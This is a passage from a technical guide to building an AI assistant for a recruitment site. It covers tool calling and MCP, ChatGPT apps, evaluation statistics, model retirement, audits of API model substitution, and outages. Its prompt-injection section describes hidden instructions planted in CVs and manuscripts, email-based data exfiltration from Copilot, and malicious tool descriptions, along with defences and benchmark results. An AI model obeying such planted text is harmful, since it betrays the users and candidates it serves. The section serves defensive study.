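In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. It dropped them about a year later. Function calling, which it added to its API in June 2023, has lasted much longer, and most providers now offer a version of it called tool calling. At first the model could request only one function at a time. That November, OpenAI let the model request several at once, so a driver could, for example, ask a car to open a window and turn off the air conditioning in one message.

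This still left a lot of repetitive work. If 10 AI applications each need to reach 20 services, and each pair needs its own connector, developers must write 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30.

Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available functions and documents in a common format. An AI application connects to the server and passes the list to the model. When the model calls a function, the application forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model. If the recruitment site ran an MCP server, a candidate could ask about her application from any assistant that supports the protocol. The site would still have to check her login and permissions, because MCP doesn't set the rules for who may see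 application A-4417.

OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, which is unusual for a standard from a direct competitor. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic therefore can't withdraw the standard or change it alone. The donation does much less to limit the influence of large AI companies, because the existing maintainers stayed in charge and those companies can pay the most people to work on the standard. The foundation also doesn't vouch for the thousands of MCP servers that third parties have written.

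At the time of the gift, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. The server count is the better guide to adoption because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. ChatGPT's apps also use MCP, and *Everything OpenAI Announced At DevDay 2026, Including Its Muse Alternative* (Jewiss, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can connect to more than 4,000 apps. That number includes every app in ChatGPT's catalogue, so it is a poor measure of how often people use them.

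The latest additions let events start tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe tasks that run when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a proposed code change is updated on GitHub. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was adding support for a proposed MCP specification that would extend these triggers to other apps. A new task on a project board could then prompt ChatGPT to read the linked documents and draft a plan while the user is asleep. Event triggers also let an outsider who can send the user an email decide when the model starts reading and what it reads.

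### Applications inside ChatGPT

Developers use an API to put the model inside their own products, but OpenAI has also been bringing outside services into ChatGPT. In October 2025 it let users work with Canva, Spotify, Zillow and a few other services inside a ChatGPT conversation, according to *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK*. Two months later it invited other developers to submit apps. OpenAI reviews them, and they must follow its usage policies and suit all audiences, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). This brings back a version of the pre-launch review that OpenAI dropped for API applications in 2023.

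Since September 2026, ChatGPT has allowed apps to have their own sidebar entry and a panel where people work while they chat. ChatGPT also recommends apps during conversations. 杨 reported that users choose which apps to connect and approve each one's access, but OpenAI decides how to rank them.

OpenAI also lets people sign in to other companies' websites with their ChatGPT accounts. 杨 (2026) reports in *ChatGPT 账号可一键登录其他网站，Notion / GitLab 率先接入* that the website receives the person's name, email address and profile picture, but no conversations, memories, files or billing details. The first six partners included Notion, GitLab and Airtable. Supabase, a database company, links the accounts automatically if the email addresses match and keeps its existing sign-in methods, according to Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026).

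Signing in is separate from paying. 凤凰网 counted 16 partners that let customers use their ChatGPT plan's allowance inside the partner's product, so the developer doesn't have to buy those tokens and add their cost to its prices.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the model's work | What OpenAI gains |
|---|---|---|
| Application calls the API | Developer | Payment for each token |
| Application runs inside ChatGPT | OpenAI or the subscriber, depending on the plan | The user's attention, the conversation, and control over review and ranking |
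| Sign-in with ChatGPT | No change | A role in the login, and normally a record of which services people connect |
| ChatGPT allowance in a partner's product | Subscriber | Another reason to keep the subscription, and use of its own models in the product |

An app inside ChatGPT would be a cheap way for the recruitment site to reach people who would never visit its website, but the site would give up much of the control described above. ChatGPT's model would conduct the conversation under OpenAI's instructions, and the site would supply functions and their descriptions. The site couldn't choose Luna to save money, require every reply to pass its own checks, or stop ChatGPT from recommending another job site. The last risk is plausible because OpenAI announced plans for its own jobs platform in 2025.

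Sign-in gives away much less, as long as candidates can also log in another way. The shared allowance saves the site money at first, but OpenAI can change what a plan includes. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, new subscribers to the $200 plan get less usage than before at the same price, and existing subscribers kept their old allowance only until 29 October 2026. A product that relied on that allowance could run out of usage earlier in the month even if its developer changed nothing.

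### Prompt injection

Documents and tool results make the assistant more useful, but they also bring in text written by other people. Prompt injection happens when a model treats such text as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in her CV, in white letters on a white background, telling the model to rank her first. The recruiter doesn't see the sentence, but the software extracts it and passes it to the model with the rest of the CV.

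People do hide instructions for models in documents when they stand to gain from it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research manuscripts, apparently aimed at reviewers who let an AI write their reviews. In some manuscripts, the instruction was to give only a positive review.

The danger grows when the model has access to private data and can send messages. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract company data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

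Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both together and has to interpret the whole text to answer the question, so a cleverly written passage can mislead it. MCP adds another risk, because the descriptions of a server's functions also go to the model. A dishonest operator can put instructions in those descriptions, either at the start or months after the site approved the server.

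### Limiting the damage

Since the model may be fooled, the site should consider what it could do if that happened. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. The assistant needs a function that reads the status of one candidate's application, but not one that changes the status, let alone a general function for searching the database. The ranking feature needs no tools.

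Private data and untrusted text should also be kept separate where possible. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out a "lethal trifecta". When all three are present, an attacker can steal data by getting the model to read text containing malicious instructions. Meta adopted a similar rule in October 2025. Without human supervision, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and change anything or communicate externally. The site can follow this rule by sending each CV to the model in a separate request with no tools, so that a hidden instruction in one application can't reach the others.

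Hidden text in an application can still affect that application's own score, and neither of these defences does much to prevent this, since the attacker only wants a better assessment. The site can compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page and flag any difference. It can also have one request copy qualifications and dates into fixed fields and a second request assess only those fields, though an applicant can still lie about them. A recruiter who reads the CV will also notice if the top-ranked candidate for a surgical post has never worked in a hospital.

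Human approval is most useful just before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a rejection. The approval screen should show the message's recipient, its text and why the system proposes sending it. Someone who has to approve 200 rejections in an afternoon will soon click "approve" without reading, so the system should ask rarely and make each request easy to judge.

OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, combine these methods. Jewiss reported that users can let a dot take some actions alone, require approval for others and block the rest, but must always handle sensitive tasks, such as changing a password, themselves. When nobody is working with a dot, it can look through connected apps only with read-only tools. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. These limits are sensible, but Shipper, who tested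 dots for a few days before launch, often had trouble with permissions. People who keep running into such trouble are likely to grant broader access to make it stop.

### How well the defences work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a widely used test with 97 everyday tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, and 629 attack cases. Its strongest general attack succeeded against GPT-4o more than half the time. One defence made the model choose the tools it would need before it read any outside text, and blocked the rest. This cut the success rate to 7.5%, which is good evidence for least privilege. The defence can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the cases. For example, if the task requires sending an email, an attacker can use the same email tool.

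A later system, CaMeL (2025), which Debenedetti built with researchers at Google, separates the work more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the rules. If an email contains a new bank account number, for example, the software can block unapproved payments to it. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with guaranteed protection against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, a loss many businesses should accept. But CaMeL isn't designed to stop an injection that only changes what a summary says, so it wouldn't protect the ranking.

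Defences that rely on the model or a classifier to recognise an attack have done worse against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

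Providers have still made progress. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on a test version of Claude for the Chrome browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its attempts. The two tests differed, so the numbers don't measure the improvement exactly, and both results come from the company that sells the product. Anthropic said 1% was still a meaningful risk. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

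Better models will make successful attacks rarer, but the harm each one can do depends on what the site has connected to the model. A successful attack on the assistant might produce a silly answer or reveal the status of the attacker's own application. If the site gave the same model access to every recruiter's mailbox and permission to send messages, one successful attack could expose thousands of candidates.

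## Testing the application and detecting changes in the model

Model providers test their models before release, and the larger providers publish long reports on the results. But no provider has tested its model with the recruitment site's system prompt, job adverts, functions and filters, all of which affect what a candidate reads.

### How sound components produce a bad answer

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how an application's components change each other's inputs, so that small effects build up. Its example is a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee types that she is feeling overwhelmed. The application looks up her recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights, and an outside classifier labels the case a mental health crisis. The application then gives a language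 model a crisis plan. The model writes a caring reply that follows the plan, and the employee's moment of stress results in a formal report about her at work.

Testing the language model alone would reveal no fault, because the model responded well to its input. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unwanted report, but wouldn't show whether the lookup or the classifier caused it. If the testers used new accounts with no message history, they would probably miss the problem.

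Neumann and Singh invented this example, and they don't measure how often such failures happen. A similar failure could happen on the recruitment site if a filter that removes personal details deleted "Philippines" from a nurse's question about her qualification. The search would then find the help page on British qualifications, and the model would summarise that page accurately. The nurse would get the wrong answer even though each component worked as intended.

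The site should therefore send each test question through the complete application and save what every component received and returned.

### Writing and grading the test cases

The site's staff could start with 500 test cases. About 300 would be real questions from the support inbox, with names removed, in roughly the proportions candidates ask them. Another 100 would be awkward questions, such as those that are misspelt, written in Polish, or about an advert that expired yesterday. The last 100 would cover foreseeable misuse, such as a candidate asking about someone else's application. Before the first run, someone would write down what a good answer to each case must contain and avoid.

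Ordinary code can do some of the grading, such as checking whether the application called the right function with the right application number. For the rest, a second model can compare each answer with the written criteria, and people should check a sample of its grades. If staff reread 100 of 460 automatic passes and reject five, the true number of passes is probably closer to 437. They should also reread some of the failures, because automatic graders sometimes reject good answers. The grading model can change too, so the site should use the same snapshot of it for every comparison.

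The staff should also set the pass thresholds before they see any results, with stricter ones for worse failures. A 90% pass rate might be acceptable for ordinary questions about vacancies, but no failures are acceptable when the test is an attempt to see another person's application. Even if none of 500 test attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 attempts a month, that would be about six leaks a month. This is another reason to put the permission check in the server's code.

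Running the tests costs little. Each case uses about 2,000 input tokens, for the system prompt, the question and three retrieved passages, and 200 output tokens. Running all 500 cases would cost about $12 on Claude Fable 5.2 and 15 cents on GPT-6 Luna, not counting any private reasoning. Most of the expense is staff time to write the cases and check the grades.

### Deciding whether a new version is worse

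Suppose the assistant passes 460 of the 500 cases before a change of model and 440 after it. The pass rate has fallen from 92% to 88%, a difference of 4 points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.88 × 0.12/500) = 0.0189,

or 1.9 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. The new model is probably worse, but the decline could be trivial or could nearly double the failure rate.

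This calculation allows for the possibility that the second run happened to get harder questions. But both runs used the same questions, so that can't have happened. A paired test avoids the problem by looking at each case separately. The results might look like this:

| | Passed after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 432 | 28 |
| Failed before | 8 | 32 |

Only 36 cases changed. If *b* cases got worse, *c* got better and there are *n* in all, the standard error is

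√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*,

which here is 1.2 points. The interval narrows to between 1.7 and 6.3 points. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would occur only about 0.1% of the time.

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both versions. If 100 cases had changed, 60 for the worse and 40 for the better, pairing would not have helped, because the interval would be 0.1 to 7.9 points, slightly wider than the independent one. The totals would still be 460 and 440, so the site has to keep the result of every case to calculate the paired interval.

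The paired results also give the staff 28 specific answers to read. If 20 of them concern visas, a better instruction or help page may fix most of the decline.

Models can answer the same question differently between runs, so some of the 36 changes may be due to chance. The staff can estimate how many chance changes to expect by running the old version twice and comparing the results. It is more reliable to run every case five times on each version and compare the averages case by case. The staff should also be careful when counting near-duplicates, since 50 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 50 different questions.

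### Releasing the change and watching live traffic

A new version that passes can go to 5% of candidates first, while the old one stays available in case the site needs to switch back. At 100,000 conversations a month, that gives about 1,200 conversations in the first week. If 2% of conversations normally go to staff, about 23 of these should. If 40 did, the site would have good reason to pause the rollout and read them. For the ranking, the site can introduce the new version one vacancy at a time, because the same model should score all applicants for a job.

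Ordinary alarms won't catch a change in answer quality, since a wrong answer still arrives on time and in the right format. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends watching the length of replies, their similarity in meaning to earlier ones, and task-specific measures of quality or satisfaction. For the assistant, these could include how often candidates repeat a question. A shift in any of these measures may only mean that candidates are asking about different things, as they might when graduate vacancies open in September. The site can check whether the model itself has changed by rerunning its fixed test cases.

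Staff should also read a random sample of live conversations each week, within the limits of what the site has told candidates about how it uses their data. If they read only complaints, they will miss candidates who believed a wrong answer. They should turn the failures they find into new test cases.

### Versions and retirement

Developers choose when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software component. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that they don't have this control over hosted models, because a provider can change the model, its safety policies or the servers behind the same address.

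Naming a snapshot instead of an alias removes most of this risk, but the behaviour behind a fixed name can still change. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the recruitment site sent scanned CVs to Luna as images, Luna would have read them less well before the fix than after it. The site would have needed to test for this change even though it was an improvement and OpenAI announced it.

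Providers eventually retire every snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

OpenAI doesn't always give the notice it promises. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for models that appear to be generally available, and the schedule doesn't explain the shorter period. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

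The terms also vary between companies. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced the model's retirement. On Microsoft's Azure, the deprecation date is when new customers can no longer start using the model. According to Microsoft's April 2026 list of *model retirements*, some models skip that stage and have only a retirement date. Azure retires fine-tuned models on a separate schedule from their base models, whereas OpenAI shuts both down together.

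An alias doesn't protect a developer from a model's retirement either. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its snapshot shut down. OpenAI's schedule lists the same shutdown date for both, 11 December 2026. OpenAI announced that date six months ahead, but the replacement it now recommends, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out only on 26 October, which left developers less than seven weeks to test it.

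Suppose the site had built its assistant on GPT-4o mini, for which OpenAI recommends Luna as the replacement. The migration would go roughly like this:

1. Find every use of the old model, including in the grading software and in any fine-tuned versions.
2. Run the full test set on the old model and save the answers, because nobody can produce this baseline after the shutdown.
3. Run the same cases on Luna and at least one alternative, with the prompt unchanged. OpenAI advises comparing outputs, speed and cost.
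4. Adjust the prompt for the new model, then test it on cases that the staff didn't use while adjusting it.
5. Release the new version gradually, and finish a few weeks before the shutdown so that switching back remains possible.

The site took two months to adjust its original prompt. If the new model needs as much work, three months' notice leaves one month for everything else, and 60 days' notice leaves no time at all. Developers can also have their software check for upcoming shutdowns in OpenAI's list of models, which includes the shutdown date of any model that has one.

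### What the 2023 study of drift measured

Much of the worry about models changing without notice goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that worked exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. The first version of the study also reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

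The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to both results. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that had switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would appear to have become much worse at the task. In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped otherwise good code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems, more than the March version had.

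*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two versions were openly presented as different. The study that compared them therefore didn't show that a model had changed under a fixed version name.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the formatting change would have broken any application that ran the code unmodified. The recruitment site's software expects plain JSON, so it would have the same problem if a new model put such marks around its replies.

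### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A host can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A customer can't detect this from one reply, because the same model can answer a question in many ways. But an outsider can collect many replies from both the API and a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

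Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used test of this kind. It compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and measures their similarity *k* as the share of positions at which they have the same token or character. If *p* and *p*′ are replies from the trusted copy and *q* and *q*′ are replies from the API, the distance between the two sources is

average *k*(*p*, *p*′) + average *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*).

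Suppose two replies agree at 60% of positions on average when they come from the same source, but at only 48% when they come from different sources. The distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.24. If the sources were identical, it would be close to zero. To check whether 0.24 could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the replies, divides them at random into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If almost none of the random divisions give a distance as large as 0.24, the sources probably differ.

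With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically caught quantised or watermarked models 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company had no part in the work.

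The test can show that two sources differ, but not why. It also needs a trusted copy of the model. An outsider can download an open-weight model, but for a closed model the only reference is the provider's own API, so the test can catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest provider. Customers can still compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones. Each week the recruitment site could send 25 of its own prompts ten times each, for under 10 cents on Luna. At the usual 5% significance level, the site would get two or three false alarms a year, so it should use 1% and repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

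### What the audits of 2025 and 2026 found

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes over time using token probabilities, which contain far more information than the generated text. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten companies and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

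Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own API, which they had watched for a combined 6.9 years. That is reassuring, but still compatible with a true rate of about one change per endpoint every two years. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and nobody has confirmed the changes. Two of the companies they asked wouldn't give details, and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. A follow-up by the same group, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), uses only the returned text.

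In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them between September and December 2025. They used fingerprinting, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed to match the model they advertised. When the researchers tried the method on six endpoints of their own, it wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time.

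The evidence that something is wrong is stronger than the evidence about which model was answering. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3% on that competition in the researchers' own test. GLM-4-9B is therefore unlikely to have produced the endpoints' mathematics answers. The fingerprinting may have misidentified the model, or the service may have used different models for different requests.

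The three services all scored about 37% on medical questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their endpoints matched the real model's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. An identity check alone would have missed this problem. Price didn't predict how far an endpoint fell short of the official API.

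Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They sent 55 questions to 24 models through the makers' own APIs and trained a classifier for each model to recognise its replies from features such as length, reasoning steps and whether the answer was right. They then asked each question five times through each gateway, for 275 replies per model.

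| Test | Maker's own API | Range across gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to "gpt-5" requests identified as GPT-5 | 97% | 13% to 97% |
| Replies to "gpt-4o" requests identified as GPT-4o | 98% | 47% to 95% |
| GPT-4o conversations that still recalled earlier facts at turn 24 | 5 of 5 | 1 to 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o bill above the published price | 0% | 0% to 63% |

Only two gateways charged more than their published prices implied, by 8% and 63%. Those figures are fairly reliable because they come from comparing the bill with the gateway's own prices and token counts. The identification rates are harder to interpret. A hidden system prompt or a lower reasoning setting could also change the length and structure of the replies, so a rate of 13% doesn't mean that the gateway replaced GPT-5 in 87% of requests. The memory test had only five conversations per gateway. Lin and colleagues treat their results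 as a snapshot and don't claim to have proved the causes. They also hid the gateways' names, so customers can't use the results to avoid the worst ones.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address the problem that honest hosts also run the same model with different settings. A host may make the model's choice of words more or less random (its "temperature"), discourage repetition or add a default system prompt. Such settings tend to shift all the replies together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few replies that look odd under any setting. Their test runs the advertised model locally and scores each reply by

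*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*)/√Σ*σ*²,

where *s* is how surprising each token is to the model, *H* is how surprising a token would be on average at that point, and *σ*² is the variance. The test first finds the temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

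The false-alarm rate of Mei and colleagues' test never exceeded 7% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a host swapped the model in 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It detected almost nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected the main 10% substitutions once Mei and colleagues had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. Mei's team, at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, was comparing its own method with rival ones, but the result is still a good reason not to read "differs from the reference" in earlier audits as "fake". The new test works only for open-weight models, and in 79% to 99% of trials it flagged a host that openly adds a system prompt.

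A dishonest host can also try to evade the audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts that recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, or that randomly mix the real model's replies with a substitute's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that is harder to evade because it avoids specially constructed questions that a host could spot. An auditor can make evasion harder still by using a customer's ordinary prompts, spread over several days and accounts.

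### What providers could disclose

The easiest improvement would be a dated public record of every change that can affect replies, including changes to numerical precision, default settings and hidden system prompts. When Gao and colleagues did their audit, only two of the nine companies disclosed any such optimisation. Each reply could also include an identifier for the exact configuration that produced it, and a gateway should add the name of the company that ran the model. This information could be false, but a customer who could prove that would have a much stronger complaint than one who had only noticed worse answers.

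Token probabilities would make independent checks far cheaper, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them. A provider could limit the risk of distillation by returning them only for the first token of a reply, and only for a few requests per account. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs no more than that. However, a dishonest host could easily recognise such requests.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that model makers offer a simple service for checking a model's identity. For closed models, the maker could publish fresh sets of prompts with large samples of genuine replies, which a reseller's customers could compare with the replies they receive. If the host cooperates, stronger proof is possible, because secure hardware can attest to what software is running and some cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model produced a reply. Chauvin and colleagues note, however, that one such cryptographic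 proof takes minutes for a fairly small model.

None of the statistical tests can compare a closed model's replies with those of an independent copy, because only the maker has a copy. An outside auditor could make this comparison if the maker deposited a copy of each snapshot, or at least let the auditor run it under supervision. The auditor could then compare the copy's replies with replies bought through an ordinary customer account, without telling the maker which account it was using.

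## Keeping the application working when the provider fails

Even a well-tested assistant stops working when the provider can't answer. The recruitment site should prepare for five kinds of failure, because the best response to one kind can be useless or harmful for another.

| Failure | What the site sees | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Full outage | Every request fails | Stop sending requests and use a fallback |
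| Raised error rate | Some requests fail, and the same request may work a moment later | Retry a few times with growing delays |
| Slowness | A reply takes 40 seconds instead of four, or never comes | Give up after a set time |
| Rate limit | The provider refuses requests above the account's limit | Slow down and delay less urgent work |
| Exhausted credit | The provider refuses everything until someone pays | Alert a person |

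OpenAI has used the same error code, 429, for rate limits and for exhausted credit, so the site's software should check the message as well as the code. Credit can run out even when automatic top-ups are turned on. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with Brex Cards* (2026) warned that payments were failing on some US business Mastercards, which could stop top-ups, and advised customers to add a card from a different issuer.

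### How database maintenance stopped ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* explains an outage on 21 November but does not give the year. Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) reported the outage the same day, so the year was 2023.

The fault was in a database used by the service that checks who is making a request, both for customers and between OpenAI's own systems. The database had a primary copy and two read replicas, extra copies that answer lookups. At 1:48 pm Pacific time, maintenance made both replicas fail at once. The primary kept running, but every request that depended on a replica failed. Engineers couldn't revive the replicas or start new ones in other regions. They eventually got two new replicas working in the same region with their service provider's help, and the outage ended at 5:21 pm, after about three and a half hours.

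At the peak, 75% of requests to ChatGPT failed, but the API was less affected. During the outage, OpenAI reported that chat completions, the part of the API that writes replies, were "only minimally impacted", while other parts were partly affected. The recruitment site's assistant might therefore have been able to write answers but not search the job adverts, because that search needs embeddings.

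OpenAI posted its first public notice about 21 minutes after requests began to fail, judging by the times in IsDown's copy of the updates, *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* (2023). A site that measured its own error rate could have switched to a fallback well before then.

According to OpenAI's *Outage on all models* (2023), the company's cloud provider scheduled the replicas for maintenance in the same window as the primary, and the whole service went down. OpenAI had had a similar failure nine months earlier. After the 2023 outage, it promised to review future maintenance in advance and keep spare capacity ready.

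Maintenance took replicas out of service again in 2026, but caused less disruption. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 4 February, errors on ChatGPT peaked at about 18% and lasted 53 minutes, while the API was unaffected. On 19 July, OpenAI took about an hour to restore ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (OpenAI, 2026). The company seems to have become better at containing these failures than at preventing them.

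### What uptime figures leave out

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) reported errors across all 14 components of the API, including Chat Completions, Embeddings and Batch. Yet on 26 November, OpenAI's status page showed 100% uptime for Embeddings and Batch, probably because OpenAI had classed the incident as "degraded performance". The page runs on software from incident.io, which counts degraded time as uptime, according to its documentation, *Status Pages*.

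The published figures for the two companies' APIs look like this:

| Provider | Period | Uptime | Downtime this would mean over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI | About three months to 26 November 2026 | 99.97% | 39 minutes |
| Anthropic | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Anthropic | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |

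The first row comes from an earlier status page by OpenAI (2026), and the last two from Anthropic (2026) in June and Anthropic (2026) in August. The rows suggest that Anthropic's API was less reliable, but the companies count outages differently. Anthropic's page runs on Atlassian software, which counts a partial outage as only 30% of a major one, according to Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*. The 11.7 hours could therefore represent up to 39 hours of partial outages. This weighting raises Anthropic's uptime figure, so it can't explain why that figure is lower than OpenAI's. Part of the gap could still come from how readily each company labels an incident "degraded", since neither counts degraded performance as downtime.

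That label can greatly change the uptime figure. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI Outage History & Uptime Record* (2026) counts degraded time as downtime and reports 83.53% uptime for OpenAI from 7 to 17 September 2026. Only two of the 13 incidents it lists were partial outages, lasting just under two hours in total. Counting only those would give about 99.2%. The lower figure understates reliability, since a degraded service still answers many requests, but the higher one leaves out 38 hours in which some customers had trouble.

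An aggregate uptime figure also doesn't show which model failed. On 19 November, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for gpt-6 Luna API requests* (2026) reported a partial outage that was still ongoing after ten minutes. A week later, the status page listed 99.995% uptime for Chat Completions, which allows only six and a half minutes of downtime in 90 days. OpenAI may have reclassified the incident, but either way a customer who used only Luna had worse service than that figure suggests. Similarly, on 22 September Anthropic's *Claude Status* (2026) showed the Fable and Mythos models back to normal while Opus 5 was still failing.

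The site therefore needs its own figure, such as the share of candidates' questions that got a usable answer within ten seconds. This figure would also count failures caused by an empty prepaid balance, which OpenAI's page didn't attribute to any component.

### How much a second provider helps

Suppose the assistant needs the site's own server, which works 99.9% of the time, a model provider at 99.5% and a vacancy database at 99.9%. The 99.5% is close to Anthropic's August figure. If the three fail independently, the assistant works for

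0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 = 0.993

of the time, or 99.3%. A month has about 730 hours, so the assistant fails for about 5.1 of them. At 100,000 conversations a month, that affects around 700.

Now add a second model provider, also at 99.5%. If its outages have nothing to do with the first one's, both are down only 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time. The assistant then works for

0.999 × 0.999975 × 0.999 = 0.998

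of the time, which cuts the failures to about 1.5 hours a month. Nearly all of that comes from the site's own server and database, so a third provider would save only about another minute. The site would do better to improve its own systems.

Outages at different providers can have a common cause. On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure company that OpenAI uses carried out routine network maintenance, and its maintenance system extended the work to equipment carrying traffic in and out of whole regions. OpenAI reported errors in its API, ChatGPT and Codex. Service had begun to recover when the infrastructure company's automatic attack protection disrupted it again. Any other model provider using the same regions could have failed at the same time.

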